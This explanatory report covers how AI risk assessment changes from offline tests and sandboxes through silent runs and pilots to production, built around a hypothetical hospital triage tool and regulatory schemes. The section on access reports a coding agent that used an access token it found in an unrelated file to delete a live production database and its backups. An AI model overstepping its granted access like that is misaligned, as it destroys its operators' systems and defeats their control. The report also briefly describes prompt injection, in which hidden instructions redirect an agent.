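# Risk assessment of AI systems at different stages of deployment, from sandbox testing to live production

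## Stages of deployment and the basic terms of risk assessment

Risk assessment of an AI system means finding out what harm the system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers usually try a system on stored data, then in a closed environment, then on a few real cases under supervision, and only later open it to everyone. Each of these steps is a deployment stage, a period defined by whom the system can affect, what it can reach and who may use it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) recommends assessing a system at several points along the way, because problems found early are usually easier and cheaper to fix.

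This section illustrates the terms with a hypothetical tool, built by a hospital's own data team, that ranks emergency department patients by urgency. It works much like the real software in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, an economic evaluation from several US emergency departments. When a patient arrives, that software uses their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems to predict the chance of intensive care or death, of emergency surgery and of admission. Within seconds it shows the nurse a suggested level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which the nurse may overrule.

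### Model, system, hazard and risk

The model in the hospital tool turns a patient's data into probabilities. The system is the model plus everything that makes it usable, including the link to the patient records, the thresholds that convert probabilities into a level, and the nurse's screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, makes the same distinction and gives the example of a chatbot, which combines a model with content filters and a user interface. The distinction matters because many safeguards, the measures that prevent or catch harmful behaviour, are outside the model. Testing the model alone can overstate the risk, since a nurse would have caught some of the errors, or understate it, since the test can't reveal a broken link to the patient records.

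Harm is damage, such as the death of a patient with internal bleeding who waited too long. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the tool's tendency to rank older patients with vague symptoms too low. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, follows safety engineering and separates the hazard from the hazardous event. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* instead uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm and "AI incident" for an event that does. The engineering sense suits a comparison of stages better because the tendency to underrate older patients may be present in the tool from its first test, long before it can hurt anyone.

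Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, and the EU AI Act uses nearly the same words. The paper also cites an older formula by Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Their version has a practical advantage because it requires assessors to say what could happen before they estimate how likely it is.

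Likelihood still needs a unit, such as one interaction or one year of use. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the chance of harm in one interaction may be tiny while the chance of some harm during a year is large. Suppose the hospital tool seriously harms one patient in 20,000 and the cases are independent. If *p* is the chance per patient and *n* the number of patients, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With the same risk per patient, that chance is about 1% in a trial on 200 patients and about 92% in a department that sees 50,000 patients a year, where two or three cases would be expected annually.

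Exposure is how many people, cases or outside systems a failure could reach, and it can change from one stage of deployment to the next. The OECD gives the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion poses a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists exposure with three other determinants of risk: the hazard, the vulnerability of whoever is exposed, and the response, which includes preventive measures. All four can differ between a laboratory and a crowded waiting room. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for tracking AI risk over time, treats risk as depending on the deployment conditions as well as the AI model.

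Severity is harder to put in numbers. Money can measure property damage but is a poor measure of lost privacy, so Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with people's rights. Where numbers are available, an assessor can calculate the expected risk by multiplying the probability of each harmful event by its severity and adding up the results. Gasiola and colleagues also warn that this sum can make a catastrophic but very unlikely event look minor.

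A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely and how severe the harm is under stated conditions, such as "one serious harm per 20,000 patients, with a nurse checking each ranking". A risk class is a category that a law or company policy assigns to the system, and it determines which duties apply. Either can change without the other. The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace but permits it there for medical purposes, in which case it counts as high-risk, as Gasiola and colleagues explain. The software may make the same mistakes in both uses. Conversely, adding a second nurse to each shift can lower the hospital tool's risk estimate without changing its class.

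The separation is not complete, because a framework may let developers use a low risk estimate to justify a lower class. Gasiola and colleagues call abusing this option "risk hacking". For example, a developer could collect very little data and then assign zero probability to every harm that has not yet occurred.

### The usual order of stages

The table gives the common sequence and the hospital tool's work at each stage.

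| Stage | What happens | What the hospital tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Developers run the system on stored data and score the output. | It ranks past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. |
| Test environment | The system acts inside a bounded, monitored technical setting that should keep its actions from the outside world. | It runs in a copy of the hospital's software with made-up patients, some with missing or garbled data. |
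| Silent run | The system works on live data, and nobody acts on its output. | It ranks every real arrival, but the nurses never see the ranking. |
| Supervised real-world test | The system takes part in a temporary trial with real people or conditions, before release. | Nurses see the ranking for 200 patients, and a senior nurse checks each one before anyone follows it. |
| Internal use | The organisation that developed the system uses it for real work. | The hospital's own emergency department uses it every day. |
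| Limited release | Selected users, or a small share of traffic, get access. | Three partner hospitals use it. |
| Production | The system is in ordinary live use, with real consequences and no fixed end date. | Any hospital can buy it, and the data team collects reports of errors. |

Two stages may have a gate between them, a decision point at which someone must produce specified evidence before the system moves on. Internal use comes before general release in this list, but errors during internal use can still harm the hospital's own patients.

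No single field supplied the whole sequence. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) is mainly about robots, vehicles and industrial equipment. Its sequence starts with offline benchmarks, followed by simulation. The real software is then connected to a simulated world, followed by the real hardware, and the last stages are a supervised field trial and continuous monitoring. Each step drops an assumption. For example, an offline benchmark fixes the inputs in advance, so it cannot show what happens when the system's own actions change what it sees next. A simulation can, though the simulated world may be wrong. Medicine uses a different sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, starts with tests on data from other places and periods, followed by a silent run, and then a randomised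 trial before routine use. Neither sequence includes internal use or limited release, which matter a great deal to software companies.

The silent run is probably the least familiar stage outside hospitals. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. This lets a team compare predictions with outcomes for actual patients without changing anyone's care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025 and found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most of the 75 reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the outputs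 against what clinicians on site had established about the patient.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that a silent run can measure how well a model predicts but cannot show whether patients do better once staff act on the predictions.

Systems often do not go through the stages in the usual order, and some repeat a stage. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted kidney obstruction in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent run. AUC measures how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages, the affected side and the image format had all shifted. After correcting for this, they ran the model silently on two further sets of patients, and its AUC was between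 0.85 and 0.91.

Other systems skip a stage because it hardly fits them. A developer can generate a chatbot's reply to a live message without showing it to the user, but cannot test a whole conversation this way, because the user's next message depends on the reply they saw. Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish silent use, use with human review before each action, use with review afterwards, and automation, and they stress that hospitals need not go through these in order. Some systems never reach the last stage, and review before each action may be the right permanent arrangement.

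A system can also be at several stages at once. The hospital tool may be in daily use in its own department while it runs silently at a partner hospital and a new version goes through offline tests. The stage therefore depends on the version and the place.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In computing, a sandbox is a technical barrier that limits what a program can access, for example by cutting off the internet or blocking files. "Test environment" is the clearer name for it. In law, a sandbox, or regulatory sandbox, is an arrangement in which an authority supervises limited development and testing of a product, often with some rules relaxed. It need not include a technical barrier.

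The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* is an example of technical sandboxing. The institute, a government research body, tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Because an agent that can run code might damage real computers during a test, the toolkit executes only the model's tool calls inside the sandbox, an isolated environment, and keeps the model itself outside. Testers choose how tightly to restrict the agent's tools, its access to the host machine and its network connections. METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations that evaluate AI models, have adopted parts of the toolkit.

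A software sandbox is a group of settings that keeps an AI system's actions inside a boundary, which is called containment. Any competent team can install one and switch it on without a regulator's permission. While the boundary holds, no member of the public takes part, and there is usually no rule that an authority would have to relax.

In Utah's regulatory sandbox, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a company a "temporary custom regulated environment" for one to three years, its director says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. One such agreement covers Doctronic, whose AI handles real patients' requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions,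 but Utah officials waived those requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not step in. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled drugs or changing a treatment plan, and in the first phase it requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request.

The state already has rules for prescriptions that humans write, and it is using real people to learn whether it can safely relax those rules for a machine. The answer depends on how patients describe their conditions, how pharmacists react and how often doctors disagree with the AI. Simulated patients could provide only part of it. The boundary in Utah is legal and consists of a list of drugs, a time limit and reports to the state. It does not settle the technical questions, and Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation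 in a regulatory sandbox for technical validation. It also did not prevent political opposition. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch, called for its immediate suspension. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the programme had grown to include pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI.

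Doctronic plans to loosen supervision, with doctors checking a 10% sample of cases in the second phase and checking cases at random in the third. The results so far come from the first phase. Over five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reported. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, the share that at least one doctor found appropriate rose to 97%. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data. The figures also cover only a period in which a doctor could stop every bad renewal, whereas in the second phase most bad renewals would go straight to the patient.

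The hospital tool reaches the same point when its trial ends and the senior nurse stops checking each ranking. Does the change of stage change the risk, even if the software stays the same? Does the evidence from the trial still apply without the nurse's checks?

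## Which assessment questions change from one stage to the next

A system's risk can change between stages even if its software stays the same, because much of that risk depends on the system's surroundings. The table lists six assessment questions about those surroundings, with answers for the hospital tool.

| Question | Offline test or test environment | Silent run | Supervised real-world test | Internal use or limited release | Production |
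|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom could it harm, and did they agree? | No patient, unless old records leak | No patient, unless live records leak | Trial patients, who can agree first | Emergency patients at up to four hospitals, few of whom had a choice | Emergency patients at every buyer, few of whom had a choice |
| What can it reach? | Stored or made-up records | Live records, but no nurse's screen | Live records and nurses' screens | The same, at up to four hospitals | The same, at every buyer |
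| Does anyone act on the output, and can they undo the result? | No | No | Yes, and a senior nurse can correct a ranking first | Yes, and a nurse can correct it until the delay does harm | As in internal use |
| Which safeguards are on? | Isolation from the real hospital | Hidden output | A check of every ranking | Nurses may overrule | Nurses may overrule, and hospitals report errors |
| How do people behave? | Testers choose the inputs | Nurses work without the tool | Nurses know someone is checking | Nurses get used to the tool | Nurses are busy, and strangers may try to game the tool |
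| Who can stop it? | The data team | The data team | The trial's leader | Each hospital | Each hospital or the seller |

### The six questions in practice

In an offline test, the tool ranks patients who left the hospital long ago, so a wrong ranking cannot hurt them. In a trial, the hospital can ask patients first, at least those well enough to answer. A system in production often affects people who never chose it, such as drivers stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025.

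For AI agents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's government, distinguishes access to sandboxed tools, to an organisation's internal systems and to outside systems. It also distinguishes agents that can only read data from those that can change it. The name of a stage does not reliably show what an agent can access or change. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a company's staging environment, where staff try out changes before they go live. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

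Whether people can undo a result depends on timing as well as on the system. A nurse can easily correct a ranking while the patient is stable in the waiting room, but not after three hours of internal bleeding. Dayos, an automation company whose case appears in the Singapore guide, uses reversibility to decide what its IT support agent may do alone. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes changes to live systems. Dayos counts everything in the first group as fully reversible, which seems generous for access requests because the wrong person may read something before access is revoked.

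Safeguards can be stronger in a test than in live use. Singh and colleagues describe a warehouse robot on a test stand with a separate network, a guarded work area and a relay that trips if the gripper's contact force exceeds a limit. The test does not include contact with a person, so they record it as a remaining risk. A real warehouse may have people walking past and no guard. Another problem is that a safeguard may have only ever worked in a test. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, therefore favour audits that check controls in live production, for example whether the logs capture the relevant interactions.

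Two customers can also run the same product with different safeguards. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files freely but by default needs approval to edit them or run commands. According to IMDA, each user or organisation can set the default permissions for a project. An assessor therefore needs to know those settings as well as whether CodeBuddy is in production.

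In live use, inputs come from people with their own aims instead of from testers. An agent that reads the open web is more exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. A closed test covers such an attack only if a tester thought of it. The hospital tool has a milder version of the problem, because patients may learn which complaints move them up the queue.

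Responsibility usually spreads over more people as a system moves towards production. The assurance framework by Kim and colleagues includes a matrix of what leaders, developers, users and others must do at each point in a system's life. Assessors also need to check who can stop the system at each stage. During the offline test, the data team can switch the tool off. In production, a nurse can overrule one ranking but cannot withdraw a faulty version. The seller can withdraw it, but may not know during the night that anything is wrong.

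Other questions should get the same answer at every stage, such as what the tool is for and what the worst credible harm is, in this case a patient dying while waiting. Developers need to know the worst harm even at the offline test, when nobody can die, because it determines which errors they should count. Confusing levels 4 and 5 is usually a nuisance, but showing a level 1 patient as level 4 could be fatal. If the hospital later used the rankings to decide who gets a bed, that would be a new purpose, and the assessment would have to start again.

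### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula combines three of the changing quantities:

expected harms = cases × failure rate × share of failures not caught

A case is a patient whose care may depend on the ranking, and a failure is a dangerous misranking. For simplicity, we assume that every misranking the nurses miss harms one patient. All figures in the next table are invented and separate from the invented figures in the previous section.

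| | Replay of old records | Pilot | One year of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 10,000 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| Dangerous misrankings, at 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 2 | 200 |
| Share that nurses catch | No nurse involved | 80% | 50% |
| Expected harms | 0 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 200 × 0.5 = 100 |

The replay produces more errors than the pilot but affects no patients, because none of its cases are live. Expected harm grows 250-fold from the pilot to production. Production has 100 times as many patients, and the nurses now miss half of the errors instead of a fifth, which multiplies the harm by another 2.5.

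The risk to each patient therefore rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000, although the software is the same. An assessor who applied the pilot's rate to production would predict 40 harms a year instead of 100. If failures are independent, the pilot has about a 67% chance of ending without any harm, so it would probably give no warning. Estimating an unknown failure rate from a pilot without harms is a separate problem.

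The formula also helps compare remedies. Halving the failure rate in production would prevent 50 harms a year, while getting the nurses back to 80% would prevent 60. Both estimates depend on the 1 in 2,000 and 50% figures, which are not fixed properties of the tool.

### How the failure rate changes

A failure rate depends on the patients and on what the assessor counts as a failure. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that the share of cases the tools ranked as less urgent than they were varied across studies from 2% (9 of 581) to 17.2% (151 of 877). The study with the lowest figure used a stricter definition limited to harm, which may explain part of the gap. In another study the rate was 11%, but none of those patients had life-threatening symptoms. A hospital that used any of these percentages as its rate of dangerous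 misrankings would probably greatly overestimate the danger.

The mix of patients matters even if the tool recognises each condition equally well. Suppose an alarm for brain haemorrhage flags 95% of scans with a bleed and 5% of scans without one. In a test set where half the scans show a bleed, 95% of its alarms are right. In a department where one scan in 100 shows a bleed, only about 16% are right. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of users of a real tool of this kind, many of whom saw false alarms as a major practical barrier. It also cites research in which repeated false alarms made people less responsive. So more false alarms may lead staff to miss more real errors, although the formula treats the failure rate and the catch rate as separate.

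### Human review in routine use

The experiment closest to the hospital tool is in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). In it, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each received 21 written cases, with AI advice that was deliberately wrong in 11. They rejected 16% of the correct recommendations and accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones (50%), even though on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones. They learned after every case whether the advice had been right, which a triage nurse seldom does. However, the patients were fictional and the participants were playing for points, so the match with the invented 50% above is a coincidence.

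Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The product did not exist, so these figures are not error rates from a real clinic. But staff in a successful pilot also see a run of correct answers, and may come to trust the system in the same way.

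Training does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free answers. Better design may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 physicians, those who saw a traffic-light rating next to each AI recommendation scored significantly higher than those who saw the recommendation alone. The ratings came from three other language models, so they can also be wrong.

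An assessor also has to decide whether doubting an AI's error counts as catching it, since a nurse who doubts a ranking but leaves it in place doesn't shorten the patient's wait. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors but revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

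Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. If one patient in 2,000 were dangerously misranked, a nurse who sees 40 patients per shift would meet such a case about every 50 shifts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were common. If the same effect applies to AI errors, the medical experiments above may overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in routine use, because in most of those experiments 30% to 50% of the advice was wrong.

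Adding reviewers does not always help. If each reviewer independently catches an error with probability *p*, a majority of three catches it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). That is about 90% when *p* is 80%, as in the hospital's pilot, but only 50% when *p* is 50%, as in production. Having two extra nurses vote on each ranking would therefore not help in production, and if *p* fell below 50%, the majority would catch fewer errors than a single nurse. Epping and colleagues saw this in their data at 10%, where the majority missed more than the average individual. Letting any one of the three nurses block a ranking would catch 87.5% of errors at *p* = 50%, but only if the nurses' mistakes were independent, and people who see the same long run of harmless cases tend to make the same mistake.

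The same people may get worse with time, but this is less certain. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that they do. It collects evidence that users tire of approving requests, stop following what the system is doing and lose the skills they would need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly argued in 1983 that operators of a well-automated system get little practice, so they are least prepared when it fails.

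Usage data are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible use of attention, but it offers little protection against an action that takes seconds and cannot be undone.

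However, radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that continued use had taught them where their tool tends to fail, and that they now recheck those findings more carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people checked an AI's work according to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in it, so checking less did not always mean trusting it blindly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance in ten of them, while in others clinicians trusted the AI too little or dismissed its alerts.

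The experiments are strong evidence that reviewers miss many errors, but they did not follow the same reviewers from a pilot into years of routine work, so a fall from 80% to 50% is plausible but unproven. A hospital should measure its own catch rate after the pilot. IMDA suggests tracking how often staff overrule the system and how quickly they respond, since few corrections may mean that staff are approving outputs without checking them. Few corrections may also mean that the tool is good. Practice cases with known errors would distinguish between the two explanations, and could also keep nurses alert. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people who got feedback on a set of images with more cancerous cells then missed fewer of these cells in the remaining images.

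### Failures that arrive together

The formula gives the same average whether 200 dangerous misrankings are spread over a year, at about four a week, or half of them occur in one night after a faulty update, but the nurses' chance of catching them differs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more work than people can review.

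The robotaxi company Waymo also had a safeguard that suited an early stage of deployment but caused trouble at a later one. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation before they go. Waymo introduced these checks in its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that during the San Francisco power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited, which added to the congestion. The company is now adapting the checks to the size of its fleet.

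According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a certain order. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The blocking also complicates a common recommendation, which IMDA shares, that agents should refuse to act when no human approver is available. That rule is sound for deleting a database, but a car that waits in a junction still blocks the road.

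The power cut mostly delayed people, but Axios points to worse possibilities, such as hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire. For the hospital tool, suppose a fault has a 1% chance each year of corrupting the rankings everywhere for one night and harming 500 patients. This adds only five to the expected 100 harms a year, but if the fault occurs, it harms as many patients in one night as are harmed in five ordinary years. More careful checking by nurses would reduce the 100 ordinary harms, but to respond to the fault, hospitals would need a quick way to switch the tool off and enough nurses who can still rank patients without it.

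## Whether a system's risk class should change with its stage

The hospital tool's expected harm rises steeply between the pilot and production. Whether its risk class also rises depends on how a framework assigns classes. Most frameworks use the system's intended purpose, its actual exposure or the capability of the model inside it.

If a system's risk class depends on its purpose, meaning what the developer wants it to do, the class changes only when the purpose does. The hospital tool is meant to influence how long sick people wait, so its class is the same on the first day of offline testing as in production. The EU AI Act classifies most systems by purpose.

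If exposure determines a system's risk class, the class depends on whom the system currently affects. The hospital tool would start in the lowest class, move to a higher one when the first patient joins the trial, and perhaps rise again as more hospitals buy it.

If a system's risk class is based on capability, it depends on what the model could do, whoever uses it and whatever its developer plans. This approach suits general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list every use in advance. Moving the system from testing to production does not change its class, but further training can, as can a better test that reveals a previously unnoticed ability.

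| What decides the class | Offline test | Silent run | Supervised trial | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | High | High | High | High |
| Actual exposure | Lowest | Lowest | Middle | High |
| Capability | None | None | None | None |

These labels for the hospital tool are illustrative. The capability class in the last row does not account for the 100 patients the tool harms each year, because those harms come from ordinary errors in an important job. A capability class measures whether someone could use a system to do something like break into a power company, and nobody could use this tool for that.

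### What assessors can know before deployment

An assessor can only use facts that already exist or are predictable. The OECD's (2022) framework for classifying AI systems separates AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field", after deployment. Three of its five dimensions apply in the lab, and all five apply in the field.

| Dimension | Applies in the lab? | Answer for the hospital tool |
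|---|---|---|
| Data & Input | Yes | Past patients' records in the lab, new arrivals in the field |
| AI Model | Yes | A statistical model that learned from those records |
| Task & Output | Yes | It predicts outcomes and suggests a level, and a nurse decides |
| People & Planet | No | Nurses use it, and patients can rarely opt out |
| Economic Context | No | Healthcare, an essential service, at one hospital or many |

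The individual questions do not divide between lab and field as neatly as the dimensions do. The hospital's data team knows from the start that nurses will use the tool, that patients will have little choice and that healthcare is an essential service, because all of this follows from the tool's purpose. The team cannot know how widely hospitals will use it. The OECD puts breadth of deployment under Economic Context and classifies it as pilot, narrow, broad or widespread. Conversely, two of the "lab" dimensions include questions about the field that the team can only answer with a forecast while the model is in the lab, such as whether it will keep learning from field data.

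An assessor can therefore settle a purpose-based class early, but has to wait or rely on a prediction to settle an exposure-based one. The OECD expects a system's classification to change when its operators deploy it more widely. However, the OECD's framework describes systems without ranking their risk, and it leaves out safeguards. Moving the hospital tool from "pilot" to "widespread" would update its description but would not create a duty unless a regulator attached one.

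### How consistently people classify systems

A class also has to mean the same thing to different people. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) describes an experiment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that developed several frameworks with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. CSET recruited 361 US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants read short descriptions of real systems, including a credit-scoring tool and a missile defence system, and made 1,831 classifications.

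Each respondent used one of four frameworks. Three had only two questions, about the system's autonomy and its impact. The fourth, from a draft of the OECD framework, had nine, including questions about the sector, the users and the type of data. Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of the respondents chose the same answer to a question about a system. The OECD-based draft met that threshold for 51% of its combinations of question and system, and the best short framework for 44%. The draft's lead came from its additional questions, since it scored only 43% on autonomy and impact alone.

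People agreed more on impact than on autonomy. With the best short framework, they classified impact consistently for five of eight systems and autonomy for only two. This is a problem for a risk class that depends on the stage, because autonomy often changes between stages. In Doctronic's Utah pilot, for example, autonomy rises when doctors stop authorising every prescription renewal. The wording of the answers also affected agreement. The best short framework, which described what the system does without human help (perceive, decide or act), produced more agreement than one that offered "high", "medium" and "low".

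Respondents sometimes agreed on the wrong rating. Of those who used the OECD-based draft, 76% rated the autonomy of a system that predicts drug interactions as medium, while experts had rated it low. The experts also disagreed among themselves on some systems, so Aiken treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency.

The experiment does not show whether people would classify a system differently during testing, because CSET described every system as already deployed. CSET also left out the question most closely tied to the stage, which is how broadly a system is deployed. According to notes from an early round with 38 people, which the OECD (2021) published, a description of a system usually lacks the information needed to answer that question. The notes also record that the draft had no question about whether people can reverse a decision. CSET's respondents were lay people who had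 only a few sentences to read, whereas a regulator can demand documents. But the regulator would still depend on the developer to report how many people the system reaches, and the developer would have a reason to understate the number.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making considers both exposure and purpose. It covers federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, such as who receives a benefit. The directive would not bind an ordinary hospital, but a hospital could easily apply the same logic.

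The directive applies only to systems that affect real clients. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classifies these systems as in production, including a small pilot or a beta test whose outputs contribute to decisions about some clients. The directive does not cover research systems that run on sample data, or in a sandbox where the results affect no real client. The government excludes them so that the requirements don't burden researchers or discourage experiments.

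This exemption covers only systems that a department uses purely for research and does not intend to use in its operations. A department testing a system it intends to use must already plan for compliance, and it should test its risk-reduction measures as well as the software. By this logic, the hospital tool would need a compliance plan during its offline tests and silent run, and the full requirements would apply from the first of the 200 trial patients.

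The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* determines a system's risk class through a questionnaire, with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III and anything higher Level IV (very high impact). A department completes the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before production, to check that the answers match what it has built. After that, it reviews the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

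Mitigation can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system with 92 risk points, or 54%, is in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 78.2, or 46%, which puts it in Level II. The directive then requires further measures based on the level. Carrying them out does not lower the level unless the department completes a new assessment.

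The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that preceded the latest amendment allowed systems to decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level III systems also needed approval from the department's deputy head, and Level IV systems from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

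A department that does not know an answer to the questionnaire must select the lowest-scoring option, which can make an early classification too low. Suppose the team cannot yet answer the questions behind 18 of the 92 points at the design stage, and the lowest options score zero. The system then scores 74 points, or 44%, and starts in Level II only because answers are missing. The second assessment should correct this, but by then the team may have designed the system without the human decision that Level III requires. A safer rule would give unanswered questions the highest score until the team can answer them.

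The US federal government classifies AI systems by the effects they could have once deployed. Memorandum M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), replaced an earlier multi-tier scheme with a single "high-impact" category, according to ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy. The category includes AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions about civil rights, access to housing or credit, or health and safety. The OMB requires minimum risk management practices for AI that could have significant impacts "when deployed". Agencies must test such a system before deployment, so they have to determine its class before it affects anyone. If a federal hospital planned to use the triage tool, it would probably have to treat it as high-impact from the start, because nurses would use its output to make decisions about patients' safety.

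The memorandum also tells agencies to stop using a system if they cannot mitigate its risks properly. With only one category, agencies have fewer boundaries to argue over than in Canada, but a system that might delay a loan falls in the same category as one that might delay treatment for internal bleeding.

### Classes that follow capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, is the best-documented example of capability classes in practice. It has two levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

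Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The level therefore stays the same when a model moves from testing to production, but it determines when safeguards are first required. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on an online forum, adds that High capability in any of the framework's three areas triggers security controls. According to the analysis, OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability at the time.

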